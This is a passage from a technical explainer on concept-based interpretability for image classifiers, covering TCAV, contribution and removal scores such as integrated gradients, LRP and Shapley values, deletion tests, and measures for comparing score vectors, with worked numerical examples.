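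This makes better use of the examples if the assumptions hold, but it only partly solves the problem. When the true sensitivity is exactly zero, the vote is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Its variance is then a third of that of a yes-or-no vote, and collecting more examples does not reduce it further. The vote also measures confidence in the sign of the effect rather than its size, so as τ shrinks, even a tiny positive sensitivity counts as nearly 1.

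### Layers, related concepts and position

TCAV scores can also change from layer to layer. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Explaining Explainability* with Elements, a synthetic image dataset in which they controlled the colours, shapes and textures that defined each class. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in another. Linear classifiers could detect the shapes with more than 93% accuracy in every layer, so poor detection does not explain the change of sign.

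Nicolson and colleagues also showed mathematically why such disagreements are hard to avoid. Two CAVs from different layers are equivalent only if adding the first to any activations in its layer adds exactly the second to the later layer's activations. This requires the layers in between to respond linearly to the first CAV, apart from a pattern that repeats each time the CAV is added. In an ImageNet network, however, agreement across 16 concepts and 6 classes averaged 0.87, on a scale from 0, where the layers split evenly on the direction of influence, to 1, where they all agree. Only 2% of cases scored 0, but 14% scored 0.5 or less.

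They advise testing several layers. They suspect that different layers represent different parts of a concept, in which case two conflicting scores could both be right. *GCAV* (2025) instead uses a global concept vector to make the layers consistent. The paper tested this by altering the example pictures for "dotted" to mislead one layer of GoogLeNet, which raised the concept's TCAV score for zebras in that layer from 0.52 to 0.96. Averaged over layers, the ordinary score rose by 62% and the GCAV score by 43%, so the global vector reduced the distortion but didn't eliminate it.

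Related concepts can inflate each other's scores. In one version of Elements, triangles were the only shapes that could be red. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were only slightly similar, but red still had a high TCAV score for "striped triangles", a class that does not depend on colour. Nicolson and colleagues consider this score misleading because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles. That shows that the network did not need red, but it could still have treated red as weak extra evidence. The researchers recommend checking the cosine similarity between CAVs before interpreting the scores.

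The counterexamples can create this kind of overlap too. When Nicolson and colleagues fitted CAVs for medical concepts in a melanoma classifier against random pictures, the CAVs were only 50–65% accurate. Using pictures that lacked the concept as counterexamples raised the accuracy to 60–75%, but CAVs with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were then often the most similar. The TCAV scores still looked convincing, because many agreed across layers and irregular features counted towards malignancy, as a doctor would expect. The team concluded that neither set of CAVs could give meaningful scores. A medically plausible result is therefore weak evidence that a CAV represents its concept. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) describes the choice of counterexamples as rather arbitrary and shows that an attacker can shift a class's sensitivity scores by manipulating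 the CAV.

If the concept always appears in the same part of the example pictures, the CAV also reflects that position. A CAV fitted to stripes on the left mainly measures sensitivity to stripes on the left. This can be useful. For the class "striped triangles on the left", Nicolson and colleagues found high scores for stripes on the left and often no significant effect for stripes on the right. Where the position bias is unwanted, randomly flipping the example pictures can help, as it did for the CAV for dark borders in the melanoma study.

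### Small steps and straight lines

A derivative describes only the effect of a very small change. Suppose the flamingo logit rises from 0 to 5 as the activation for feathers rises from 0 to 2, and then stays at 5. In a picture where the activation is 4, the sensitivity to feathers is zero, although removing them completely would lower the logit by 5.

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, criticise TCAV for relying on such small steps and for assuming that a single direction can represent a concept. They copy the part of the network after the cut, retrain the copy to detect the concept, and compare its outputs with those of the original network on a representative set of inputs. A concept is necessary for a class if every input that the network assigns to the class has the concept, and sufficient if the network assigns every input with the concept to the class. This method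 avoids derivatives, but it measures the overlap between concept and class, so if every zebra in the set stood on grass, grass would seem necessary even if the network did not use it.

Concept activation regions have a similar drawback. Crabbé and van der Schaar define a TCAR score, which is the fraction of a class's pictures whose activations fall inside the concept's region. They compared TCAR and TCAV scores with the true share of each class that shows the concept, according to human labels:

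| Data | Correlation for TCAR | Correlation for TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

The results show that regions detect concepts well. But the TCAR score does not involve g, the part of the network after the cut, so it measures how often a concept is present, not whether the network uses it. Its close match with labels of presence is therefore unsurprising, and TCAV's weaker match is not necessarily a fault. Concept Gradient, a 2023 method by Andrew Bai and colleagues, allows nonlinear concepts but is closer to TCAV in purpose because it still measures how fast the output changes.

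High sensitivity scores also leave open the possibility that the analyst has missed a more important concept. Yeh and colleagues describe a completeness score for this, which measures how much of the network's accuracy survives when the later layers receive only information from the chosen concepts:

completeness = (accuracy from concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of network − accuracy of guessing)

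If the network is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 10% of the time, and predictions from the concepts alone are right 70% of the time, completeness is (70 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 0.75. Leaving out a single concept can greatly reduce completeness. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, the output depends on whether the number of features present is odd, and each feature is equally likely to be present or absent. The full set has a completeness of 1, and leaving out any one feature reduces it to 0.

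## Contribution and removal scores for a single prediction

Two pictures can have identical sensitivity scores even though different concepts produced their logits. Suppose that a network computes its zebra logit as

2 × stripes + 0.5 × grass + 1 × snout

Input A has activations of 2, 1 and 1 for these concepts, and input B has activations of 1, 5 and 1. Both logits are 5.5 and both gradients are (2, 0.5, 1). The difference appears only after multiplying each weight by its activation:

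| Input | Stripes | Grass | Snout | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| B | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 5.5 |

Stripes account for most of A's logit, but grass makes the largest contribution to B's.

The logit here is a plain sum, so it is easy to divide up. Available methods can divide a logit differently if it is not a sum.

### Gradient times activation

The simplest contribution score multiplies each concept's activation by its gradient:

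scoreᵢ = uᵢ × ∂g/∂uᵢ

where uᵢ is the activation of concept i and g is the part of the network after the cut. It needs only one backward pass, and for a linear logit it gives exactly the contributions in the table.

When a concept is a direction that spans several neurons, Doumanoglou and colleagues use both its decoding and its encoding direction. In the earlier example, one neuron responded to stripes and bright light and another only to bright light, so the decoding direction was (1, −1) and the encoding direction (1, 0). Suppose the neurons have activations of 5 and 2 and class weights of 2 and 1. The decoding direction gives the strength of the stripes, 5 − 2 = 3. The encoding direction gives their weight for the class, 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2, so the stripes contribute 3 × 2 = 6 to the class score. Using the decoding direction for both steps would give a weight of 1 and a contribution of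 3.

Gradient times activation can badly misstate a concept's contribution when the logit is nonlinear. For example, suppose the flamingo logit from the previous section, 2 × max(0, feathers + red − 3), is applied to a picture with activations of 3 for feathers and 2 for red. The logit is 4 and both gradients are 2, so the scores are 6 and 4, which add up to 10 rather than 4. The score can also be too low. If the logit has levelled off, the gradient is zero and so is the score, even if the concept contributed a lot to the logit reaching that level.

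### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages the gradient along a path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline u′, usually zero for every concept, to the picture's activations u:

scoreᵢ = (uᵢ − u′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂uᵢ(u′ + α(u − u′)) dα

For the flamingo picture, the activations grow together from (0, 0) to (3, 2). The gradient is 0 for the first 60% of the path and 2 for the rest, so its average is 0.8. The scores are 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 for feathers and 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for red, which add up to the logit of 4. In general, the scores add up to the change in output between the baseline and the picture. This is the completeness property that Dhamdhere and colleagues wanted. In practice, researchers approximate the integral. Fel and colleagues used 30 points along each path.

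Kim, Han and colleagues extended the method in *Decompose the Model* (2024) to also score how much a concept in one layer contributes to a concept in a later one. They tested it on 20 ImageNet pictures by adding or removing the earlier concepts in order of score and measuring the later concept's response. The response changed much faster than with a random order, although that is a weak baseline. When they added concepts, the response sometimes rose above its original value, then fell back once they reached the concepts with negative scores.

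### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, took a different approach. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the logit and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. At each step, it divides the relevance of neuron j among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what each one supplied:

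Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the activation of neuron i times the weight of its connection to neuron j, and zⱼ is the sum of zᵢⱼ over all i. For each neuron j, the fractions add up to 1, so the relevance in every layer adds up to the logit. *What is relevant in a text document?* calls this the layer-wise conservation principle.

The scores depend on whether the constants that many networks add in each layer count as inputs. In the flamingo example, if the −3 is ignored, feathers get 3/5 of the logit and red gets 2/5, or 2.4 and 1.6, the same as with integrated gradients. If the −3 counts as an input, feathers get 6, red gets 4 and the constant gets −6. The scores for feathers and red are then the same as with gradient times activation.

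Dividing by zⱼ also makes the scores unstable when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. If two neurons supply 5 and −4.9 to a neuron with a relevance of 1, then zⱼ is 0.1 and they receive 50 and −49. The epsilon rule keeps the denominator away from zero:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε × sign(zⱼ)) × Rⱼ

*Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses ε = 1 for the classification layer. With this value, the two neurons receive scores of about 4.55 and −4.45. These are much smaller in magnitude, but they sum to only 0.09 instead of 1. The epsilon rule therefore conserves relevance only approximately, and the loss is greatest where zⱼ is small compared with ε.

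In a linear model, each input contributes its weight times its value. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* presents layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) as a generalisation of this to deep networks. Marco Ancona and colleagues found that LRP's epsilon rule is equivalent to gradient times activation under certain conditions. According to Fel and colleagues, the conditions include a zero baseline and no added constants.

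### Concept relevance propagation

LRP gives every neuron a relevance on the way back to the pixels, so adding up the relevance within a channel gives a contribution score for its concept. The final heatmap, however, mixes all the concepts together. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, separate them by restricting the backward pass to one concept:

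1. Pass the logit of the chosen class back to the layer that contains the concept.
2. Set the relevance of every other channel in that layer to zero.
3. Continue the backward pass to the pixels.

The resulting heatmap shows where in the picture the concept's relevance comes from. Because relevance is conserved, the heatmap's values add up to the concept's contribution score. Stopping the backward pass at an earlier layer shows which simpler concepts the chosen one depends on. For a picture of a bee-eater, for example, the relevance of an "animal on branch" concept came from concepts for wood and colourful feathers.

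Relevance can distinguish concepts that have similar activations. Achtibat and colleagues found four channels in a VGG-16 network that responded to buttons and keys. For a picture of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons counted towards the class and a channel for keyboard-style keys counted against it. For a laptop, the signs were almost reversed. The fourth channel was active in both pictures but had little or no relevance to either class, though it was highly relevant to "typewriter keyboard".

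They also tested whether concept relevance propagation helps people judge if a black border around a picture had affected the prediction. Each type of explanation was tested on 25 people. Those using concept relevance propagation were right in 89% of the cases where the border mattered and 73% of those where it did not. Those shown pixel heatmaps from integrated gradients were right in 54% and 50%, about what guessing would give. The first group also saw example pictures for each concept, so the study tested the whole presentation and not just the scores.

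### Removing one concept

A removal score compares the output with and without the concept:

scoreᵢ = g(u) − g(u with uᵢ set to its baseline)

A removal score can show whether the network could have made the same prediction without the concept. Contribution scores do not show this. Achtibat and colleagues found that a network relied partly on a watermark to recognise a picture of a safe. They set the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark to zero, one after another, and concluded that these channels helped the network but were not decisive.

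Removing concepts one at a time overstates their combined influence when they raise the logit only together. In the flamingo picture, removing either feathers or red lowers the logit from 4 to 0, so each scores 4 and the total is twice the logit. The method understates their influence when one concept can replace the other. If either stripes or a mane is enough for a logit of 5, removing just one of them changes nothing, and both score 0.

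### Shapley values

Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-wise or Class-wise?*, give the example of a guitar. The strings are important, but without the body the network cannot tell a guitar from a violin. The researchers account for such interactions between parts with Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a group's gains fairly among its members.

Imagine starting from the baseline and adding the concepts one by one, recording how much each addition changes the output. A concept's Shapley value is the average of its changes over every possible order. For N concepts this is

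φᵢ = (1/N) Σₖ [1 / C(N−1, k−1)] Σ_S [v(S) − v(S without i)]

where v(S) is the output when only the concepts in S are present. The inner sum covers every set of k concepts that includes i, and C(N−1, k−1) is the number of such sets.

In the flamingo picture, whichever concept is added first leaves the logit unchanged and the second raises it by 4, so each concept averages 2 over the two orders. With stripes and a mane, whichever is added first raises the logit by 5 and the second adds nothing, so each averages 2.5.

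Shapley values are the only scores that meet four conditions. The scores add up to the total change in output. Concepts that always make the same difference get the same score, and a concept that never makes a difference gets zero. If the output is the sum of two functions, each concept's score is the sum of its scores for those functions.

For the flamingo picture, the five methods give these results:

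| Score | Feathers | Red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.4 | 1.6 | 4 |
| LRP, ignoring the constant | 2.4 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Removal | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The result of a comparison can depend on the method. A second picture with activations of 2 for feathers and 3 for red also has a logit of 4. Its removal scores and Shapley values are the same as the first picture's, because both concepts are indispensable in both pictures. With integrated gradients, feathers contribute more in the first picture and red contributes more in the second.

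The main drawback of Shapley values is the amount of computation they require, which grows exponentially with the number of concepts. Ten concepts form 1,024 subsets, and 25 form more than 33 million. CONE-SHAP, a method by Li and colleagues, scores segments of an image and considers only how each one interacts with adjacent segments and segments of similar content. The computation then grows only polynomially, but approximations of this kind can slightly violate the conditions above.

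An earlier method, ConceptSHAP, applies Shapley values to the completeness score of a set of concepts, so it describes a class rather than a single picture. Li and colleagues object that class-level scores give a steering wheel the same importance in every picture of a car, even when no steering wheel is visible.

### The choice of baseline

Fel and colleagues use a baseline of zero for every concept. This is a natural choice for concepts from non-negative factorisation, whose activations cannot fall below zero. It is harder to justify for a concept activation vector, because the activation along it can be negative.

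The baseline can also be the average picture. Suppose that the average activations in the zebra example are 1.5 for stripes, 3 for grass and 1 for snout, which also gives a logit of 5.5. With this baseline, A's contributions are 2 × (2 − 1.5) = 1 for stripes, 0.5 × (1 − 3) = −1 for grass and 0 for snout. B's are −1, 1 and 0. The two score vectors point in opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −1, whereas their similarity was 0.74 with a baseline of zero. Both figures are correct, but the average baseline compares how the inputs differ from the average, while the zero baseline compares everything that makes up their logits.

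The concept shift from A to B is (−2, 2, 0) with either baseline, because subtracting one vector from the other cancels the baseline. The shift is therefore safer for comparing inputs than cosine similarity when the choice of baseline is arbitrary. However, the cancellation depends on the logit being linear, so at an earlier cut the shift can also change with the baseline.

### The deletion test

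Researchers often use a deletion test to check how faithful scores are, as Leino and colleagues did with VGG16. They remove concepts in order of score, and a faster fall in the output indicates better scores. For input B, removing concepts in order of contribution lowers the zebra logit from 5.5 to 3, then 1, then 0. Removing them in order of sensitivity lowers it more slowly, to 3.5, then 2.5, then 0, because the gradient ranks grass last.

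Fel and colleagues call this test C-Deletion and measure the area under the curve, where lower is better. They also use C-Insertion, which starts with no concepts and adds them in order of importance. A third test, C-μFidelity, removes random sets of concepts and measures how well the drop in output correlates with the sum of the removed concepts' scores.

They proved that four scores are optimal in all three tests when the cut is at the penultimate layer, the one just before the logits. The four are gradient times activation, integrated gradients, removal, and RISE, which averages the output over random masks that leave the concept in place. At this cut, the logit is

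logit = Σᵢ uᵢ (vᵢ · w) + b

where vᵢ is the vector of concept i, w is the list of class weights and b is a constant. Removing a set of concepts lowers the logit by exactly the sum of their terms, so the best order for deletion removes the largest terms first. Any score that ranks concepts by uᵢ(vᵢ · w) is therefore optimal for deletion and insertion. For a perfect correlation in C-μFidelity, it is enough that each score is a positive multiple of this term plus a constant.

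The theorem assumes that the output is a logit, that the network receives the sum of the concepts in place of its original activations, and that removing a concept means setting it to zero. It therefore does not account for the reconstruction error, which was large in the team's own experiments, and it does not apply to earlier layers. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) cited the theorem in *ConSim* when they chose gradient times activation to explain text classifiers.

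CRAFT uses Sobol indices, which are not among the four. To compute them, it multiplies each concept by a random number between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the output's variance depends on each concept. For a linear logit, this amounts to squaring each contribution and dividing by the sum of the squares, which gives 0.93, 0.01 and 0.06 for input A. Squaring removes the sign, so a concept that lowers the logit by 3 gets the same score as one that raises it by 3.

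A score that is optimal in these tests can still be unsuitable for comparing inputs. At the penultimate layer, with no added constant, a concept's RISE score is half the sum of the logit and the concept's contribution. The scores are 4.75, 3 and 3.25 for input A and 3.75, 4 and 3.25 for input B. They rank the concepts correctly within each picture, but every score includes half the logit, which raises the cosine similarity between A and B from 0.74 to 0.98. Deletion tests cannot detect this problem because each test uses only one picture. Doubling all of A's scores would also leave A's deletion result unchanged, but it would change the concept shift between A and B.

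Some deletion tests are also circular. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) writes the score for a class as a sum of concept contributions and tests these contributions by subtracting the largest ones from that sum. The score falls by exactly the amount subtracted, so the test would succeed regardless of how the original network worked.

### FaCT's exact contributions

At earlier layers, where the theorem does not apply, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues obtained exact contributions by changing the network. As well as computing its logits only from the learned concepts, FaCT uses B-cos layers in place of ordinary ones. A B-cos neuron with a weight vector w of length 1 and input x has the output

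(w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B−1)

where B controls how strongly the neuron favours inputs that point in the same direction as its weights. There is no added constant. Once x is known, the cosine is just a number that can be multiplied into the weights, so the neuron is linear for that particular input. Multiplying the weights of successive layers together gives each concept a single effective weight for the class. Its contribution is its activation times this weight, added up over all positions in the picture. The contributions add up exactly to the logit. In one example, an early-layer concept for the colour yellow contributed 4.3% of the logit for "school bus".

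However, a concept's exact contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. For example, a neuron with B = 2 might have weights of 0.6 and 0.8 and inputs of 4 and 3. The weighted sum is 4.8 and the cosine is 0.96, so the output is 4.6 and each input contributes 2.3. Setting the second input to zero removes its term from the sum and also lowers the cosine to 0.6, so the output falls by 3.2 rather than 2.3. Contributions that add up to the output are not necessarily faithful either, since equal shares for all concepts would also add up to it.

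The accuracy drop of less than 3% on ImageNet is measured against B-cos networks without the concept step, so it excludes any accuracy lost by replacing an ordinary network with a B-cos one. Allowing more concepts to be active per picture improves accuracy but makes the explanations longer. The concept step adds little computing time. One network took 104 seconds to process 50,000 pictures without the concepts and 108 to 112 seconds with them.

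To compare the exact contributions with approximate scores, the team ran deletion tests on 400 pictures from 50 classes. Removing concepts in order of their exact contributions lowered both the logit and the accuracy much faster than ordering them by gradients or Sobol indices, especially at earlier layers. But the baselines could have been stronger. Gradients measure sensitivity rather than contribution, and the Sobol estimates used only 4 sets of random samples, compared with 32 in CRAFT, because even 4 sets required more than 32,000 passes through the network for each picture. The tests did not include gradient times activation or integrated gradients.

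Part of the early drop came from a few concepts that were active in every picture. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that these represent the average activations. When they repeated the test but left these concepts in place, the sudden drop disappeared, and the exact contributions still performed best. Concepts like these can also distort comparisons. If they contribute a lot to every logit, they make all score vectors look similar, so it helps to repeat a comparison without them.

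### Why one class and not another

Contributions to a single logit do not show why the network scored that class above a similar one. Suppose that the horse logit in the zebra example is −1 × stripes + 0.5 × grass + 1 × snout. Subtracting it from the zebra logit gives a margin of 3 × stripes, which is 6 for A and 3 for B. Grass made the largest contribution to B's zebra logit, but it does not affect the margin. Because the margin comes entirely from stripes for both inputs, they look much more alike when the output is the margin than when it is the zebra logit.

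In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) apply integrated gradients to this margin, with a baseline of zero. Leino and colleagues had already used the difference between two logits with their sensitivity scores, as in the sports car example. With the new scores, a positive value means a concept supports the first class over the second, and a negative value means the reverse. Each score also splits into the concept's effects on the two logits, which distinguishes a concept that supports both classes about equally from one that affects neither.

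They tested the method on a ResNet50, with ten concepts for each class. One concept found in pictures of beagles had a strongly negative score for "beagle" against "English foxhound", so it favoured the foxhound. Another was important for beagles in general but mattered much less to the choice between these two breeds. Several concepts raised both logits, so their effects on the comparison partly cancelled. When the alternative was a Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confused with beagles less often, more concepts clearly favoured the beagle.

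Visser and colleagues removed the top two concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes. This changed the margin more than removing two random concepts, and more than removing the two most important concepts for the class as a whole, especially when they chose concepts that favoured the other class. For beagles and foxhounds, however, the removal also affected the evidence for dogs in general, so the chosen concepts were not specific to the difference between the two breeds.

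Because ten concepts reproduce the activations imperfectly, the team advises caution about the exact size of the scores and puts more trust in their order and sign. For the 202 pairs, they therefore removed concepts from the original activations, which preserves whatever the reconstruction leaves out:

a′ = a − (a · v)v

where v is the concept vector, scaled to a length of 1. This also has a side effect. Vectors from non-negative factorisation are usually not perpendicular, so removing one concept also removes part of any other concept that overlaps with it.

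### Unusual internal states

Removing a concept can put the network into a state that no real picture would produce. Suppose removing the stripes lowers a zebra logit by 7 points, 4 because the stripes are missing and 3 because the later layers respond unpredictably to a combination of concepts that never occurred in training. A deletion test would attribute all 7 points to the stripes. The problem also affects removal scores and Shapley values, which use the same kind of incomplete input, and it tends to get worse as a test removes more concepts. It may account for some of the sharp drop with FaCT's always-active concepts, which are a likely example because the network never processes a picture without them.

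Rebuilt activations can be unusual even before anything is removed. Fel and colleagues measured how far they were from the nearest real activations. In ResNet50, the distance was 0.36 for principal component analysis and 0.29 for both k-means and non-negative factorisation. Principal component analysis can produce negative values in a layer whose real activations are never negative.

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reviews several attempts to solve this problem for tests that delete parts of the input. ROAR retrains the network on the altered inputs so that they are no longer unfamiliar. But the retrained network may learn to use a different cue, which would make the deleted one seem unimportant even if the original network had relied on it. ROAD fills in the gaps instead of retraining. Its developers also showed that the shape of a deleted region can reveal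 the class. For example, a bird-shaped hole might reveal that the image showed a bird. The paper's own method, ETU, gives the network a complete input by generating a new version without the concept. The result is reliable only if the generator changes nothing else.

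## How similarity between two score vectors is measured

A similarity measure reduces two score vectors to a single number, and different measures can give opposite verdicts on the same inputs. As an example, take inputs A and B from the zebra example and add an input C, whose activations are twice those of A. The contributions are then:

| Input | Stripes | Grass | Snout | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
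| A | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| B | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| C | 8 | 1 | 2 | 11 |

B has the same logit as A but gets more of it from grass. In C, each concept contributes twice as much as in A, so the proportions are the same. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, lists more than ten measures for such comparisons. Some use the size of the scores, and others use only their order.

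### Measures that use the size of the scores

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared scores. For A and B this is 10.25 / (4.15 × 3.35), or 0.74. For A and C it is 1, the maximum, because doubling every score changes a vector's length but not its direction. Cosine similarity therefore ignores the overall strength of the evidence.

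Euclidean distance, ‖a − b‖, is the length of the difference between the vectors. It is 2.83 for A and B and 4.15 for A and C, so by this measure B is closer to A than C is. It does not distinguish a change in the balance between concepts from a change in all the scores at once.

Mean squared error is the squared Euclidean distance divided by the number of concepts, which gives 2.67 for A and B and 5.75 for A and C. With a fixed list of concepts, it ranks pairs in the same order as Euclidean distance. However, concepts missing from both inputs lower the average. In one pair of street scenes from Safaei and colleagues, 8 of the 19 concepts had scores of exactly zero in both images. Averaging over the other 11 would have made the error 1.7 times as large.

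Researchers disagree about whether comparisons should reflect the overall size of the scores. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) uses cosine similarity to compare the logic of explanations and not their scale. For C-DFF, Safaei and colleagues chose mean squared error on unscaled scores because it preserves magnitude and penalises large changes more heavily. The formula matters less than the scaling, because if both vectors are scaled to a length of 1, half the squared Euclidean distance between them equals 1 minus their cosine similarity.

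A difference in strength often comes with a difference in output, as it does for A and C. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that a fair test of an explanation method should compare only inputs that have both similar pixels and similar logits. Inputs with similar pixels can produce different outputs. In one of their examples, random noise that barely changed an image made the network misclassify it about half the time.

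Mahalanobis distance judges each difference by how much the scores usually vary:

d(a, b) = √((a − b)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − b))

where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table showing how much each concept's score varies and how the scores vary together. If they vary independently, this amounts to dividing each difference by the concept's standard deviation before computing the Euclidean distance. Suppose the standard deviations are 4 for stripes and 1 for grass and snout. A is then 2.06 from B but only 1.50 from C, because a change of 4 in stripes is ordinary and a change of 2 in grass is not.

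The Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlations between concept scores. Suppose the scores for two concepts each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. If both scores rise by 1, the distance is 1.05. If one rises by 1 and the other falls by 1, it is 3.16, although the Euclidean distance is 1.41 in both cases.

Dreyer and colleagues tested whether this extra information helps assign pictures to one of eight related animal classes. Replacing Euclidean distance with a probability based on the covariance matrix raised accuracy from 68.6% to 71.3% on one network and from 63.9% to 66.5% on another, but only from 56.1% to 56.4% on a third. The matrix is also hard to estimate from few pictures because it contains many distinct numbers, 131,328 for a layer with 512 channels.

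### Measures that use only the order

Spearman's rank correlation replaces each score with its rank and computes the correlation between the ranks. With no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between concept i's two ranks and n is the number of concepts. The order is stripes, snout, grass for A and grass, stripes, snout for B, so ρ is −0.5. Kendall's tau instead counts the pairs of concepts that are in the same order in both lists, subtracts the pairs in opposite orders and divides by the total number of pairs. For A and B it is −0.33.

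Ranks are useful when two sets of scores are on different scales. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) compares explanation methods by rank because one of them, LIME, distributes its scores over fewer features, so its scores tend to be higher. But ranks discard the gaps between scores, so swapping two concepts adjacent in rank counts the same whether their scores are 1.01 and 1.00 or 4 and 1. Kiourti and colleagues repeat an earlier criticism that ranking measures penalise changes unfairly.

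Another option is to compare only the top concepts. Jaccard overlap divides the number of concepts in both top lists by the number in at least one. The top two are stripes and snout for A and grass and stripes for B, so the overlap is 1/3. This measure ignores the order within the top group and everything below it. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also uses rank-biased overlap, which averages the overlap of the top one, top two and so on, with more weight on the top of the list. With the paper's weights, the rank-biased overlap of A and B is 0.56.

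| Measure | A and B | A and C | Closer to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.74 | 1 | C |
| Euclidean distance | 2.83 | 4.15 | B |
| Mean squared error | 2.67 | 5.75 | B |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2.06 | 1.50 | C |
| Spearman's rank correlation | −0.5 | 1 | C |
| Jaccard overlap of the top two | 0.33 | 1 | C |

The majority in favour of C means little, because cosine, rank correlation and top overlap are all unaffected by scale.

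### Choices that can change the verdict

**Normalisation.** Dreyer and colleagues divide each score by the sum of the absolute scores, which gives percentages. A and C both become 73% stripes, 9% grass and 18% snout, so even the Euclidean distance between them is zero. But changing one concept's score alters the percentages of all the others. If grass contributed 5 to A's logit instead of 0.5, the share for stripes would fall from 73% to 40%, although stripes still contributed 4.

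Taking absolute values of the scores, like the squaring in CRAFT, hides whether a concept raises or lowers the logit. It also inflates cosine similarity. Two long vectors of random scores, drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, have a cosine near 0 with their signs and near 0.64 without them. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) first rejects any explanation method for which more than 15% of the signs differ between two models' explanations, then computes a correlation for the remaining methods.

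Dreyer and colleagues add up a channel's relevance over all positions in the picture, so their scores reflect how much of the picture a concept fills. C-DFF instead averages the evidence over the area of each labelled region. If a second, identical zebra appeared in a picture, the sum for stripes would roughly double, but the average would stay about the same.

The similarity between two score vectors can depend on the layer. Suppose one picture shows a dog's ears and another its snout. Their scores may differ at a layer with separate concepts for ears and snouts, but be similar at a later layer where both activate a "dog head" concept. Dreyer and colleagues generally got better results from later layers when they used score vectors to identify classes and detect outliers. Later layers are therefore a sensible default for those tasks, though differences at earlier layers are still real.

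Researchers can score each input for its own predicted class or score both for the same class. For example, the earlier horse logit becomes −1 × stripes + 0.5 × grass + 1 × snout + 2 if a constant of 2 is added. Given two inputs with activations of 1 for grass and snout, the network then narrowly labels the one with 0.7 for stripes "zebra" and the one with 0.6 "horse". If each is scored for its own class, the cosine similarity of their score vectors is only 0.18, because stripes count for zebra and against horse. If both are scored for zebra, the similarity is above 0.99. Using the same class is therefore better for checking whether the network processed two inputs alike, while using separate classes shows what supported each label.

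### What counts as similar

A similarity of 0.74 is hard to interpret without a reference value. If all scores are positive, even unrelated vectors point in broadly the same direction. For example, two long vectors of random scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75. Real inputs are a better reference than random numbers because some concepts contribute to almost every picture. Suppose that the average similarity is 0.60 for pairs from different classes, 0.85 for pairs from the same class, and 0.97 for repeated runs on a single input. A pair at 0.84 is then about as similar as a typical same-class pair, and a pair at 0.97 is as similar as repeated runs on one input.

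Repeated runs matter when a method relies on random sampling or a random starting point. Hwang and colleagues studied SHAP, a family of methods that approximate Shapley values, on tables of data such as credit records. In one example, two runs on the same refused loan shared none of their top three features. Euclidean distance often made the scores look stable even when the top features had changed. To judge the size of these differences, the team compared them with differences between randomly generated scores and between partly shuffled rankings. Consistency between runs does not show that the scores are right. One sampling method, which summarises the data in clusters, gave more consistent scores, but they could be far from those obtained with the full data.

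Safaei and colleagues find the important pixels by searching for a small change to the image that alters the output. When they restarted this search five times on each of six images, the resulting maps had an average cosine similarity of 0.905 for a steering network and 0.96 to 0.97 for two others. So a similarity of 0.90 between the maps of two different images would be weak evidence that the steering network treats those images differently, but stronger evidence for the other two networks.

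Fixed thresholds vary widely with their purpose. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains the uncertainty of language models, requires repeated runs to have a median cosine of at least 0.99, a rank correlation of at least 0.95 and an overlap of at least 0.80 among the top 20 items. It also limits the Euclidean distance to 10% of the second vector's length. This relative distance depends on the order of the vectors, and is 0.5 from A to C but 1 from C to A. The paper describes all these limits as practical choices. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) uses similarity thresholds of only 30% to 60%.

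A threshold should come from different data than the pairs it is applied to. For C-DFF, Safaei and colleagues used the 90th and 95th percentiles of the distances in three driving scenes as thresholds for two other scenes. The lower threshold necessarily passes 90% of the original pairs, however different they are, so a pair that passes is no more different than usual but not necessarily similar. The thresholds also depend on the scenes. For one network, the 90th percentile was 0.00040 in the first three scenes and 0.00017 in the other two.

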